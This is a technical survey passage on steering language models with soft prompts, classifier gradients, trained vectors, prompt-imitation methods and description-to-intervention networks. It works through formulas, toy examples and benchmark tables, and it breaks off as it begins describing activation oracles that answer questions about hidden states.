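PPLM repeats this optimisation at every token. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) timed it at 37.4 seconds for 20 tokens, against 0.78 seconds for plain GPT-2 Large. A soft prompt is optimised only during training, and the same vectors are then reused for every text.

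The obstacle is the sampling step, which blocks the gradient. Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, let the gradient through with a softmax at low temperature, the same formula as Gumbel-softmax without the noise. If o is the list of raw scores for the next token, the model's choice becomes

v(w) = exp(o(w) / τ) / Σ_u exp(o(u) / τ)

For small τ, v is nearly a one-hot vector. It feeds two models. The generator, GPT-2 Large, has an embedding table M_G, and the classifier, a fine-tuned small GPT-2, has a table M_D of its own with shorter embeddings. The next inputs are

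v · M_G for the generator and v · M_D for the classifier

If v puts 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "fine", each model receives 0.9 times its own embedding of "good" plus 0.1 times its own embedding of "fine". The classifier can't use the generator's vectors, but it can use weights over tokens if both models have the same vocabulary. After a fixed number of steps, the classifier scores the whole soft text, and gradient descent updates the 30 prompt vectors by backpropagating the loss through every step.

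A low temperature τ makes the soft text resemble real text but leaves a useful gradient mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. With two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the slope of the top token's weight v with respect to its own score is v(1 − v)/τ. This is 0.197 at τ = 1 and 0.00045 at τ = 0.1, over 400 times smaller.

Ajwani and colleagues trained each prompt on 480 sentence openings from GPT-4 and tested it on 64 others. Their claim to need only a few hundred examples excludes the classifiers' training data, which consisted of 6,000 film reviews, 36,000 Yelp reviews and 96,000 formal and informal sentences. On film reviews, according to an outside classifier, 61.5% of texts had the right style with the prompt, compared with 58.3% for PPLM and 29.2% for GPT-2 Large on its own. On a test of this size, the lead over PPLM is two or three texts. For formality the difference was large, at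 82.3% against 35.4%.

Their headline figures are higher, at 92.7% for film reviews and 88.5% for formality, and come from drawing three texts and keeping the best. The selection used only perplexity and variety of wording, so it is hard to see why the share with the right sentiment should rise by 31 points. The single-sample results seem safer to rely on.

### Letting the classifier weight the candidates

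DisCup avoids the soft text altogether. Zhang and Song take sentences from a training set and, at each position, do the following:

1. Ask the frozen GPT-2 Large for its most probable next tokens, the candidates.
2. Append each candidate c to the sentence so far and let a classifier compute d(c), the probability that the result has the attribute.
3. Turn these into weights s(c) = softmax(d(c)/α) and s′(c) = softmax((1 − d(c))/α), where α is a temperature.
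4. Adjust the soft prompt to reduce −Σ s(c) log p(c) − Σ s′(c) log(1 − p(c)), where p(c) is the probability the model gives c with the prompt in place.

With three candidates at d = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and α = 0.2, the weights s are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and s′ is the same list in reverse. The first sum raises the probability of the favoured candidate, and the second lowers that of the disfavoured one. The classifier only has to return numbers, because the gradient passes through p(c), which varies smoothly with the prompt. The candidates come from the model's predictions, which keeps the steered text close to what the model would write without steering.

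Zhang and Song trained the classifier on film reviews and the prompt on the same reviews without their labels. They then tried to generate positive continuations of 5,000 neutral and 2,500 negative openings from the web, and used an external classifier to grade the sentiment. Perplexity is measured with GPT-2 Large, and the last column gives the share of texts that contain words typical of the training reviews.

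| Method | Positive, neutral openings | Positive, negative openings | Perplexity | Film words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 113.5 | 3.5% |
| Soft prompt fitted to positive reviews | 78.1% | 40.9% | 38.2 | 69.6% |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 60.6 | 3.5% |
| Classifier picks tokens during writing | 96.9% | 56.0% | 228.8 | 1.8% |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 65.0% | 48.7 | 3.2% |

DExperts is an earlier method that reweights the next token with two fine-tuned models, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite. The soft prompt in the second row was trained to predict positive film reviews, and it learned to write about films as well as to be positive. About 70% of its continuations contained film vocabulary, compared with 3% for DisCup. This is probably the best argument for using a classifier instead of sample texts, because a prompt trained on samples can also learn other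 features they share, whereas a classifier can pick out one property in texts on any subject.

The grader and the guiding classifier were trained on the same Stanford collection of film reviews, so they may share some mistakes. Human ratings still support the ranking, with DisCup scoring 7.8 for relevance and 6.9 for fluency, compared with 5.8 and 6.5 for DExperts. The prompt needed only about ten vectors. Training on a thousand unlabelled texts gave competitive results, and training on five thousand gave the best. Generating 20 tokens took 0.94 seconds, close to the speed of the plain model.

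### Non-linear classifiers and several attributes

Steering towards two concepts at once by adding their vectors works badly when the vectors are far from orthogonal. In a small Llama model, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for "concise" and "expert", and one of 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" (*ORBIT*). If the vectors have unit length, adding the first pair moves the state by only 0.55 along each direction, while adding the second moves it by 1.46, so one steering strength can't suit both pairs.

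*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vectors with one non-linear classifier for all the attributes, a method called K-Steering. The classifier is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on hidden states at the last token position. Its gradient depends on the hidden state. For example, a concept that is present when two numbers in the state, x and y, differ could have the score |x − y|. The gradient is (1, −1) at (2, 1) and (−1, 1) at (1, 2). Adding half of its own gradient to each state raises both scores from 1 to 2. Adding half of (1, −1) to both states would raise the first score by the same amount but lower the second to 0.

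Let T⁺ be the attributes the user wants and T⁻ those to avoid. The loss is

L(h) = −(average score of T⁺) + (average score of T⁻)

and step k of the update is

h ← h − αγᵏ ∇L(h), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

where γ now stands for a decay rate that makes later steps smaller. The user can change T⁺ and T⁻ from one request to the next without retraining. Steering towards an attribute the classifier doesn't know is another matter: Ghasemi and colleagues point out that it means training a new classifier.

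A non-linear classifier doesn't necessarily detect concepts better than a linear one. In *SwordBench* (2026), which studied representations of images, linear classifiers matched non-linear ones. According to *RAPTOR* (2026), non-linear probes can predict better but don't give a single vector to store and reuse. The argument for K-Steering is therefore that its gradient changes from state to state.

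Oozeer and colleagues built two sets of questions, one that a model can answer in six conversational tones and one that it can answer in ten debating styles. For each method and combination of attributes, they searched for the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-Mini still judged the answers coherent. A second classifier, trained on separate data and applied to the last layer, then measured how much the probability of the wanted tones had risen. The table compares the difference of means with K-Steering, which used one gradient step at one layer.

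| Tones at once | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11 → 0.37 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| Two | 0.13 → 0.21 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.09 |
| Three | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.07 |

In each cell, the number before the arrow is for the difference of means and the number after it is for K-Steering. K-Steering did better in eight of nine cases, although the paper's text reports that it did better in all nine. But with three tones, neither method moved the probability by more than 0.09, so steering several attributes at once remained weak.

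These measurements come from a probe, and its score for a steered state may not reflect the text the model generates. Oozeer and colleagues checked this on the 15 combinations where the two methods differed most, by having a language model grade the answers. The grader and the probe rated the same method higher in 10 of the 15. Random guessing would agree with the probe at least that often 15% of the time. In the other five, the grader rated the difference of means higher.

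In all six comparisons, accuracy on a general knowledge test was the same to three decimals with K-Steering as with no steering. Steering with the difference of means lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The exact match could mean that K-Steering does little damage to the model's general knowledge, or that it barely affected the answers to these questions.

K-Steering's advantage also disappeared when both methods steered every layer. On six pairs of debating styles, one wanted and one unwanted, each method won twice and two pairs were ties. Oozeer and colleagues also tried removing a style outright. From a state h and the gradient v of the unwanted style's score, they computed

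h′ = h − 2 × (h · v / v · v) × v

which flips the component along v instead of merely deleting it. This beat the corresponding linear method on six of ten debating styles but on none of the six tones. Ghasemi and colleagues, in turn, report that their own method, a rotation that needs no training beyond differences of means, outperformed K-Steering on the tone questions.

### Raising the score without the concept

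All of these methods face the objection that a classifier's score means little far from the ordinary texts or hidden states it was trained on, yet gradient steps go wherever the score rises fastest. Small changes across many dimensions can add up to a large rise in the score. For a probe with 4,096 weights, each either 0.02 or −0.02, shifting every number in the hidden state by 0.05, with the sign of its weight, raises the score by 4,096 × 0.02 × 0.05, or about 4.1. That is enough to raise a probability of 0.12 to 0.89.

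A linear probe at least fails in a way that is easy to detect. It always pushes along w, so a few test prompts will show whether w steers the model. A non-linear classifier, or one whose gradient passes through the whole language model, pushes differently in each case, and success on one prompt is weaker evidence about the next. (Models that answer questions about hidden states raise the same worry, which a later section takes up.)

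In the most direct test, Ajwani and colleagues trained soft prompts with the classifier's loss alone, then with an added loss that measures how much the prompt changes the model's predictions. Each cell gives the share of texts that an outside classifier labelled as having the right style, followed by the perplexity.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 29.2%, 12.5 | 39.6%, 11.7 | 19.8%, 7.9 |
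| Classifier loss only | 35.4%, 60.3 | 41.7%, 81.7 | 77.1%, 64.9 |
| Classifier and fluency loss | 61.5%, 25.0 | 57.3%, 20.6 | 82.3%, 24.9 |

With the classifier's loss alone, perplexity rose five- to eightfold, and the outside classifier's scores for sentiment barely improved. On Yelp, the share of distinct words fell from 0.86 to 0.38, so the prompt was evidently producing repetitive text that the guiding classifier scored well. Adding the fluency loss restored the variety and raised the style score. If the fluency loss had only traded the concept for fluency, the style score would have fallen, which suggests that much of the original optimisation had exploited the classifier.

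This loss may detect repetition that an ordinary fluency score would miss, because it compares the text with what the model would have written without the prompt. Perplexity still ended at two to three times its unsteered level, and the penalty can't detect fluent text that merely contains words the classifier scores highly.

Limiting the choice to tokens the model already finds probable does not by itself keep text fluent. In the DisCup experiments, one baseline used a classifier to pick tokens during writing, from candidate lists of the same size as DisCup's. It had the highest score for positive text from neutral openings, but also by far the highest perplexity, 228.8. A long sequence of tokens can be implausible even if each was among the model's top 70. DisCup's texts were much more fluent, though longer candidate lists still increased both control and perplexity.

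Smaller steps also help, because the gradient describes the score only near the current state. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each unit of x up to x = 3 and falls by 1 per unit after that. From x = 1, a step of 2 reaches the top, while a step of 6 lands at x = 7, where the score is lower than at the start. Oozeer and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the step size and took up to ten steps. Small steps improved the result steadily, medium ones peaked within a few steps, and large ones made the text incoherent and brought the score to zero. They made this comparison on only one pair of debating styles, and each step adds computation. Von Rütte and colleagues also found that strong guidance with plain linear probes turned the output into gibberish. Small steps limit this damage but don't correct a classifier whose gradient points in the wrong direction. When von Rütte and colleagues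 steered with a probe for appropriate answers, they raised or lowered the model's compliance with all requests.

Using several classifiers can improve the direction itself. For linear probes, averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights. If each probe's weights equal a shared useful direction plus an independent error, averaging four probes halves the typical size of the error. This fits the result in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, where an average of several probes steered better than the difference of means. But probes trained on the same examples will share errors that come from those examples, and averaging does not remove shared errors.

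There is less evidence for text classifiers. PPLM, DisCup and K-Steering each guide the model with one classifier per attribute, or one for all attributes, and use another only to grade the output. A search guided by every available classifier would need a new grader, as the search in *Mix and Match* did when it used both of its measures.

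## Optimising on example answers

If an oracle writes or filters the example answers before the first gradient step and isn't used again, the optimiser can't drift towards odd text that the oracle happens to score highly. It can still reproduce mistakes in the examples, or other features they share, such as the film vocabulary in the DisCup experiments.

### Making the example answers probable

The simplest objective makes the example answers as probable as possible while the vector acts on the hidden states. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, the paper that introduced the steering benchmark, trained a method called ReFT-r1 in this way. For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote answers to ordinary questions that worked the concept in. The Gemma model under study supplied answers without it. With 72 answers of each kind, ReFT-r1 learns a single unit-length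 vector w that both detects the concept and brings it out:

1. At every token position i of a training text, compute the activation aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. Average the k largest activations and call the result s.
3. Add the vector at every position with that strength: hᵢ′ = hᵢ + s w.
4. Adjust w by gradient descent to reduce

−[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + …] + λ × (sum of the activations outside the top k)

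Here x is the question, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, P is the probability under the steered model, and λ is the weight of the second term, the penalty. If a text has four tokens with activations 6.4, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, and k is 2, then s is 4.1 and the penalty is 3.0λ. The first term favours a w that makes the answer probable, and the penalty favours a w that responds to only a few tokens, as a good detector should.

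When someone uses the vector, there is no finished answer to compute s from, so ReFT-r1 adds w at a fixed strength, as with a difference of means.

Averaged over two Gemma models and two layers in each, ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 for steering on a scale from 0 to 2. The score combines concept presence, fluency and relevance. The difference of means scored 0.239, a probe's direction 0.098 and a written prompt 0.894. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the other two directions. With ReFT-r1, a text with the concept outscored a text without it 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the difference of means.

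Wu, Arora and colleagues also trained a single free vector on the likelihood term alone, with no limit on its length. It scored 0.026 on average and 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The objective probably didn't cause these low scores, because later work used it at the same layer and scored far higher. A constant vector trained on likelihood scored 0.504 in *Steer Like the LLM*, and another scored 0.568 in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which varied the steering strength during training. The difference seems to come from how the researchers handled length and strength, which also determined whether the vectors of Bao and colleagues in the third section worked.

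The grading may favour trained vectors over prompts, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training material and grades the steered answers. Steerling's Mistral judge, described in the fourth section, had the same dual role. GPT-4o-mini also writes the prompts for the prompting baseline, and these may include examples, but each vector is fitted to 72 of GPT-4o-mini's answers.

### Preferring one answer to another

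The likelihood loss pushes up the answers with the concept and ignores the plain ones. Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS, the method of Wu, Yu and colleagues, uses both. Each training example is a question x with two answers, y⁺ with the concept and y⁻ without it, which have n⁺ and n⁻ tokens. Let p₀ be the model without steering and p₊ the model with the vector added. The first comparison is

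D⁺ = (β⁺/n⁺) log p₊(y⁺ | x) − (1/n⁻) log p₊(y⁻ | x)

β⁺ = max(log p₀(y⁻ | x) − log p₀(y⁺ | x), 1)

The second comparison runs in the other direction. Let p₋ be the model after an edit that removes the concept direction v from the hidden states:

h′ = h − (ReLU(h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

D⁻ = (β⁻/n⁻) log p₋(y⁻ | x) − (1/n⁺) log p₋(y⁺ | x)

β⁻ = max(log p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p₀(y⁻ | x), 1)

Training adjusts v to reduce −log σ(D⁺) − log σ(D⁻), so adding v must make the model favour the concept's answers, and removing the same vector must make it favour the plain answers. In the toy model of the first section, with v = (4, 3), removing v takes the German state (5, 4) to (−0.12, 0.16), which has no component along v.

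The weight β⁺ is larger when the unsteered model assigns a lower probability to the concept's answer, y⁺. For example, if y⁺ and the plain answer y⁻ each have ten tokens, and their log probabilities are −8 and −5, then β⁺ is 3. Raising the log probability of y⁺ by 1 raises D⁺ by 0.3, while lowering that of y⁻ by 1 raises it by only 0.1. A vector that made both answers less probable by the same amount would lower D⁺ and increase the loss.

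An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures how far the preference has moved since training began. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the vector too close to the original model when the concept is an unlikely one, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the plain answer starts 200 units of log probability ahead. Once the vector has cut that lead by 50, BiPO's loss at full strength, −log σ(0.1 × 50), is only 0.007, so training almost stops with the plain answer still 150 ahead. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loss for learned words in the third section also measures change from the starting point, and it worked well.

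The table gives steering scores for a single vector under each objective. The Gemma-2 models were steered at layer 20 towards 500 concepts, and the Gemma-3 models towards 100.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Likelihood | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

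RePS beat likelihood on all four models, but by only 0.01 and 0.04 on the two larger ones. The written prompt stayed well ahead, though RePS beat it at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.756 to 0.698. Wu, Yu and colleagues credit part of their results to drawing a random strength for each training step, which made training much more stable under both objectives.

Extra parameters didn't help the larger models. LoRA trained with RePS scored 0.950 and 0.982 on the Gemma-3 models. LoReFT, which applies small trained matrices to hidden states, scored 0.651 and 0.436 on the same models. A more thorough search for good settings might have raised these scores.

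The removal term can help when the aim is to suppress a concept. With a negative strength, the RePS vector suppressed concepts better than the likelihood vector on Gemma-3-12B (1.035 against 0.912, again out of 2) and Gemma-3-27B (1.031 against 0.940). On the Gemma-2 models, the likelihood vector was slightly better. Prompts that told the model to avoid the concept scored higher than both vectors on every model.

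### What a prompt does to each token

If prompts steer so well, a vector could be trained to copy them. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs treat a prompt as a kind of vector steering that the model performs on itself. They first let the model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt. Then they run the same answer through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it, and subtract the hidden states at each answer token i:

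Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Because the answer is the same in both runs, Δᵢ contains only the effect of the instruction. Adding Δᵢ to the hidden states of the plain run would reproduce the prompt's effect at that layer exactly.

Two assumptions reduce these many differences to one steering vector:

1. All the differences lie along one direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢ z.
2. The strength cᵢ is the same at every token.

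Under both assumptions, Δᵢ is αz for every token, which is ordinary steering with a constant vector. Heyman and Vandeputte find the first assumption plausible for many concepts, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, but find the second false. On Llama-3.2-3B, with an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user and agree too readily), the strength varied greatly from token to token. It was high at sentence boundaries and where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

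This fits a result from *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which found that steering vectors were reliable when built from states where the model was about to produce the target behaviour, and much weaker when built from states after the behaviour had appeared.

A toy example shows how much error a constant strength can leave. Suppose three answer tokens have the states (4, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1) without the instruction, and (8, 4), (2.8, 1.6) and (1, 1) with it. The differences are (4, 3), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0). All lie along the unit vector z = (0.8, 0.6), with strengths of 5, 1 and 0, so the first assumption holds. The best constant strength is the average, 2, which leaves a squared error of 3² + 1² + 2² = 14, compared with 26 without steering.

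Heyman and Vandeputte replace the second assumption with a weaker one, that the strength at a token depends on that token's hidden state before steering. The idea comes from how attention works. An instruction can affect a later token only through attention, and attention weights depend on a dot product between something computed from the token's state and something computed from the instruction. Their Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR, therefore computes the strength from the state:

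hᵢ′ = hᵢ + α × ReLU(hᵢ · w + b) × z

Training fits the vectors w and z and the number b, and leaves α as a single setting for the user. In the toy example, w = (2, 0) and b = −3 give strengths of 5, 1 and 0, which reduces the error to zero. The fit won't be this exact on real states, but the method needs only about twice as many numbers as a constant vector.

PSR can act at one layer or at all of them, with a separate w, b and z for each layer. Heyman and Vandeputte compare maximising the likelihood of the prompted answer with a new objective, imitation, which minimises the mean squared difference between the hidden states of the steered and prompted models over the steered layer and every later layer. An added term keeps the ReLU from returning zero for every token.

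Judges select the example answers that the vector learns to imitate. For the personality tests, the researchers sampled 10 answers to each combination of 20 questions and 5 instructions, 1,000 in all. One judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, another scored its coherence, and the researchers discarded answers that received below half marks on either. The trait score also served as α during training, so answers that showed the trait weakly were paired with weaker steering, and the learned strength had to capture only which tokens to steer. Because the vector learns only from answers where the prompt worked, it can in principle steer better than the prompt itself.

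### Results of imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits, including sycophancy, on three models. Steering with a stronger vector produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so they searched for the strength at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones and compared trait scores at that strength, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the vectors below except the difference of means come from the imitation objective.

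| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, setting the steering strength separately for each token added 9 to 25 points. Steering all layers added more, and per-token strength then made little difference. PSR at all layers scored higher than the instruction on all three models, but the margin was clear only on Qwen.

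AxBench covers many more concepts, and Heyman and Vandeputte steered towards 500 of them per model. The training answers again came from a stronger model. A written prompt scored 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B.

| | 2B, likelihood | 2B, imitation | 9B, likelihood | 9B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.633 | 0.903 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 0.618 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
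| Constant strength, all layers | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 1.053 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 0.690 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 1.120 |

The full method, PSR at all layers with imitation, scored 0.871 and 1.120 on the two models, beating prompting on both. The other results were less consistent. With a single layer, imitation was the worse objective for the 2B model but the better one for the 9B model, where per-token strength made no difference to it.

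PSR beats prompting because it brings in the concept more often, but its answers are less relevant to the question. On the 2B model, PSR's concept score was 1.064 against 0.719 for the prompt, and its relevance score was 1.427 against 1.760. On the 9B model, its concept score was 1.202 against 1.055, and its relevance score was 1.743 against 1.858. Someone who cares mostly about a useful answer might still prefer the prompt.

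Prompting did best relative to the trained vectors on IFEval, a test in which a script checks whether an answer obeys an instruction. The version used here asks for 12 kinds of format, such as a title or text without commas, and for answers in 14 languages. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed. The vectors in it were trained on likelihood, which did better than imitation in most cases.

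| | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and strength per token, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

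The written instruction did better on Phi-3-mini and on Gemma-2-9B, where it led by 14 points. This is partly because five of the formats take a number or a phrase, as in "Include two sections", and a vector trained for "sections" cannot take the "two" as input. Without those five, PSR at all layers beat the instruction on three of the four models, but Gemma-2-9B still followed the format more often with the written instruction (85.4% against 78.1%).

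For several kinds of instruction, the imitation loss barely fell during training, which suggests that the prompt's effect on hidden states doesn't lie along one direction. Maximising likelihood works better in these cases because the vector only has to produce the right output, and can do so through hidden states that differ from the prompt's.

The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. An instruction and a vector together scored 7 to 24 points higher than the instruction alone on every model, and coherence fell by at most 6 points out of 100.

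### From a written description to an intervention

ReFT-r1, RePS and PSR all need a new training run for every concept. A network that turns a description of the concept into an intervention needs only one, and a user can then type in a concept that nobody has trained a vector for. The network trains on the same kind of example answers, but for thousands of concepts, and has to learn how a description relates to its answers.

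In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Gemma without its later layers to turn a description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. A small network converts the copy's last hidden state into the vector. They trained the copy on up to 16,000 AxBench concepts with the likelihood loss and kept the steered model fixed. They built three versions. The first receives only the description, so it produces one fixed vector per concept. The second also receives the user's question as text. The third, which performed best, uses attention to draw on the steered model's hidden states for that question, so its vector changes from question to question.

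FLAS, the method of Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each hidden state in several small steps instead of one. A trained block v takes the current state, a time t and the concept's description c, and returns a direction to move in. Starting from the original state, FLAS repeats

h ← h + (T/N) × v(h, t, c)

FLAS changes the state in N steps. Each step adds T/N times the output of a learned function v, and t then rises by T/N. T acts as the steering strength, and the defaults are N = 3 and T = 2. If v always returned the same vector δ, the steps would add up to Tδ, and FLAS would be ordinary steering with strength T. Because v depends on the state, the direction can change from step to step and differ between tokens. K-Steering, in the previous section, also takes several steps that depend on the state, but it computes them from a classifier's gradient, whereas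 FLAS learns them from example answers.

Jin and colleagues train the block to maximise likelihood, using only answers that show the concept and drawing T at random between 0.5 and 2. They add a penalty when the directions for different concepts are too similar. Without this penalty, the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932, and text at high strengths broke down.

The next table compares the methods at layer 20. The training data included the "seen" concepts but not the "new" ones, and it didn't include the test questions.

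| | 2B, seen | 2B, new | 9B, seen | 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and question | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and hidden states | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

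The best version of HyperSteer did better on new concepts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had trained for, but it matched prompting only on concepts seen in training. FLAS beat prompting in every column using the same strength for all concepts, whereas ReFT-r1 has its strength tuned for each concept. FLAS overtook prompting only once it had trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and it was still improving at 16,000.

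However, FLAS's lead of 0.022 over prompting on new concepts for the 9B model is too small to show that FLAS is better. AxBench doesn't publish its list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew 100 of their own and took the prompting scores from earlier work. On the 2B model, the 95% confidence interval for FLAS extended about 0.046 either side of its score, so its lead of 0.253 on that model is large enough to trust.

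*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to model the hidden states of texts that fit a given description, without using the likelihood of answers. Training mixes a real hidden state a₁ with a random one a₀ as (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁. Given the mixture and the description, the network learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from noise to the real state. To steer, UniSteer moves a hidden state part of the way back towards noise under a description of the current text, then forward again under a description of the text the user wants. The distance it moves back sets the steering strength.

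On a ten-concept part of AxBench, UniSteer scored 0.74 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.56 and 0.60 for LoReFT trained on each concept. LoReFT scored higher on Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.42 against 0.36. Shi and colleagues didn't report a prompting score, and they tuned the guidance setting for each model and test, so these scores are weak evidence on whether UniSteer can replace a prompt. On requests with ten constraints, UniSteer raised the share satisfied by Qwen2.5-7B from 10.4% to 13.1%, which is still low.

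*MetaSteer* (2026), a newer method in this family, steers a model towards a concept using a description of it, without further training. Its aggregate scores beat the best reported baselines on AxBench and the language benchmark CLaS-Bench.

### Where a single fixed vector falls short

HyperSteer gives the cleanest comparison between a fixed vector and one that adapts to the question. On Gemma-2-2B, the version that receives only the concept description scored 0.512 on seen concepts, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.509. A fixed vector therefore does about as well when a network predicts it as when gradient descent fits it directly. Letting the vector depend on the question's hidden states raised the score to 0.742 on the 2B model, and from 0.751 to 1.091 on the 9B model. HyperSteer still adds the same vector at every token within an answer.

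FLAS also varies the displacement between tokens. The total displacements of two tokens in the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294, where a constant vector would give 1. The paths also bend. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the late ones, with similarities below 0.25, while the late steps pointed in largely similar directions.

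Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved paths that differ by token. Their measurements alone don't show this, because a network that is free to vary its output will usually do so, whether or not the variation is useful. Their ablations give better evidence that the extra steps help, since the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837 with one step instead of three. They didn't run the matching test for variation between tokens, which would have forced every token to move by the same amount.

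The PSR experiments did include such a test, and the results suggest a smaller role for per-token strengths. On Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector in every layer scored 1.053, against 1.120 with per-token strengths and 0.903 for a constant vector in one layer. Adding a fixed vector at each of the other layers can therefore recover much of what one vector at one layer misses. Heyman and Vandeputte also saw a model make up for some of the difference itself. When they added a constant vector at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, its effect ten layers later had begun to vary from token to token in a pattern like the prompt's.

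Zhu and Zhu give a reason why adapting to the question should matter more than the number of steered tokens. They argue that steering can match the effect of a longer prompt, and their argument also holds when several tokens share one displacement. But the displacement needed depends on the hidden state. When the question changes, the old displacement keeps working only if the hidden state changes in certain directions, and each additional prompt token or steered token can rule out more of those directions.

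## Language models as judges of hidden states

K-Steering needs a new classifier for any concept its existing one wasn't trained on. HyperSteer and FLAS accept new concepts as written descriptions, but only after training on example answers for thousands of other concepts. Another option is a language model that takes a hidden state as input and answers questions about it, so a new concept requires only a new question. The model outputs probabilities over tokens, so gradients can flow from its answer back to the hidden state.

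### Training a model to answer questions about hidden states

The method comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, who first posted it in December 2024. They copy the model under study, the target model, and fine-tune the copy, which they call the decoder, to answer questions about the target's hidden states. They build and use a training example as follows:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction, a user message and a fitting answer, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", "What color is the sky?" and "It be blue, matey".
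2. It also writes a question about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?", and the answer "Like a pirate".
3. The target model processes the text, and the researchers record its hidden states at layer 15.
4. The decoder receives a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question. The recorded hidden states replace the placeholders' embeddings, and training makes the written answer more probable.

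In some examples the hidden states come only from the user's message and the reply, or from the message alone, because the decoder could otherwise learn to copy the word "pirate" from the instruction's hidden states. A question about the sky doesn't mention pirates, but the instruction still affects the question's hidden states through attention.

Pan and colleagues trained the decoder on 16,732 such examples. To test it, they told Llama-3-8B to act as one of 25 scientists and gave the decoder only the hidden states of the user's messages. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4, which saw the whole conversation. In another test, the decoder named a country's currency from a hidden state for the country in 86.9% of cases, compared with 17.7% for linear probes. The probes did better at naming an athlete's position (75.9% against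 65.2%).

*Activation Oracles* extended the training data to about a million examples of three kinds. Some are the questions about instructions from *LatentQA*. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest ask for up to 20 tokens before or after the position the hidden states came from, and can be made from any text because they need no labels. The resulting models, called activation oracles, work on hidden states from several depths of the target model.

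They also take in hidden states differently. If r is the oracle's own state at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the vector to read, the oracle continues with

r′ = r + ‖r‖ × v / ‖v‖

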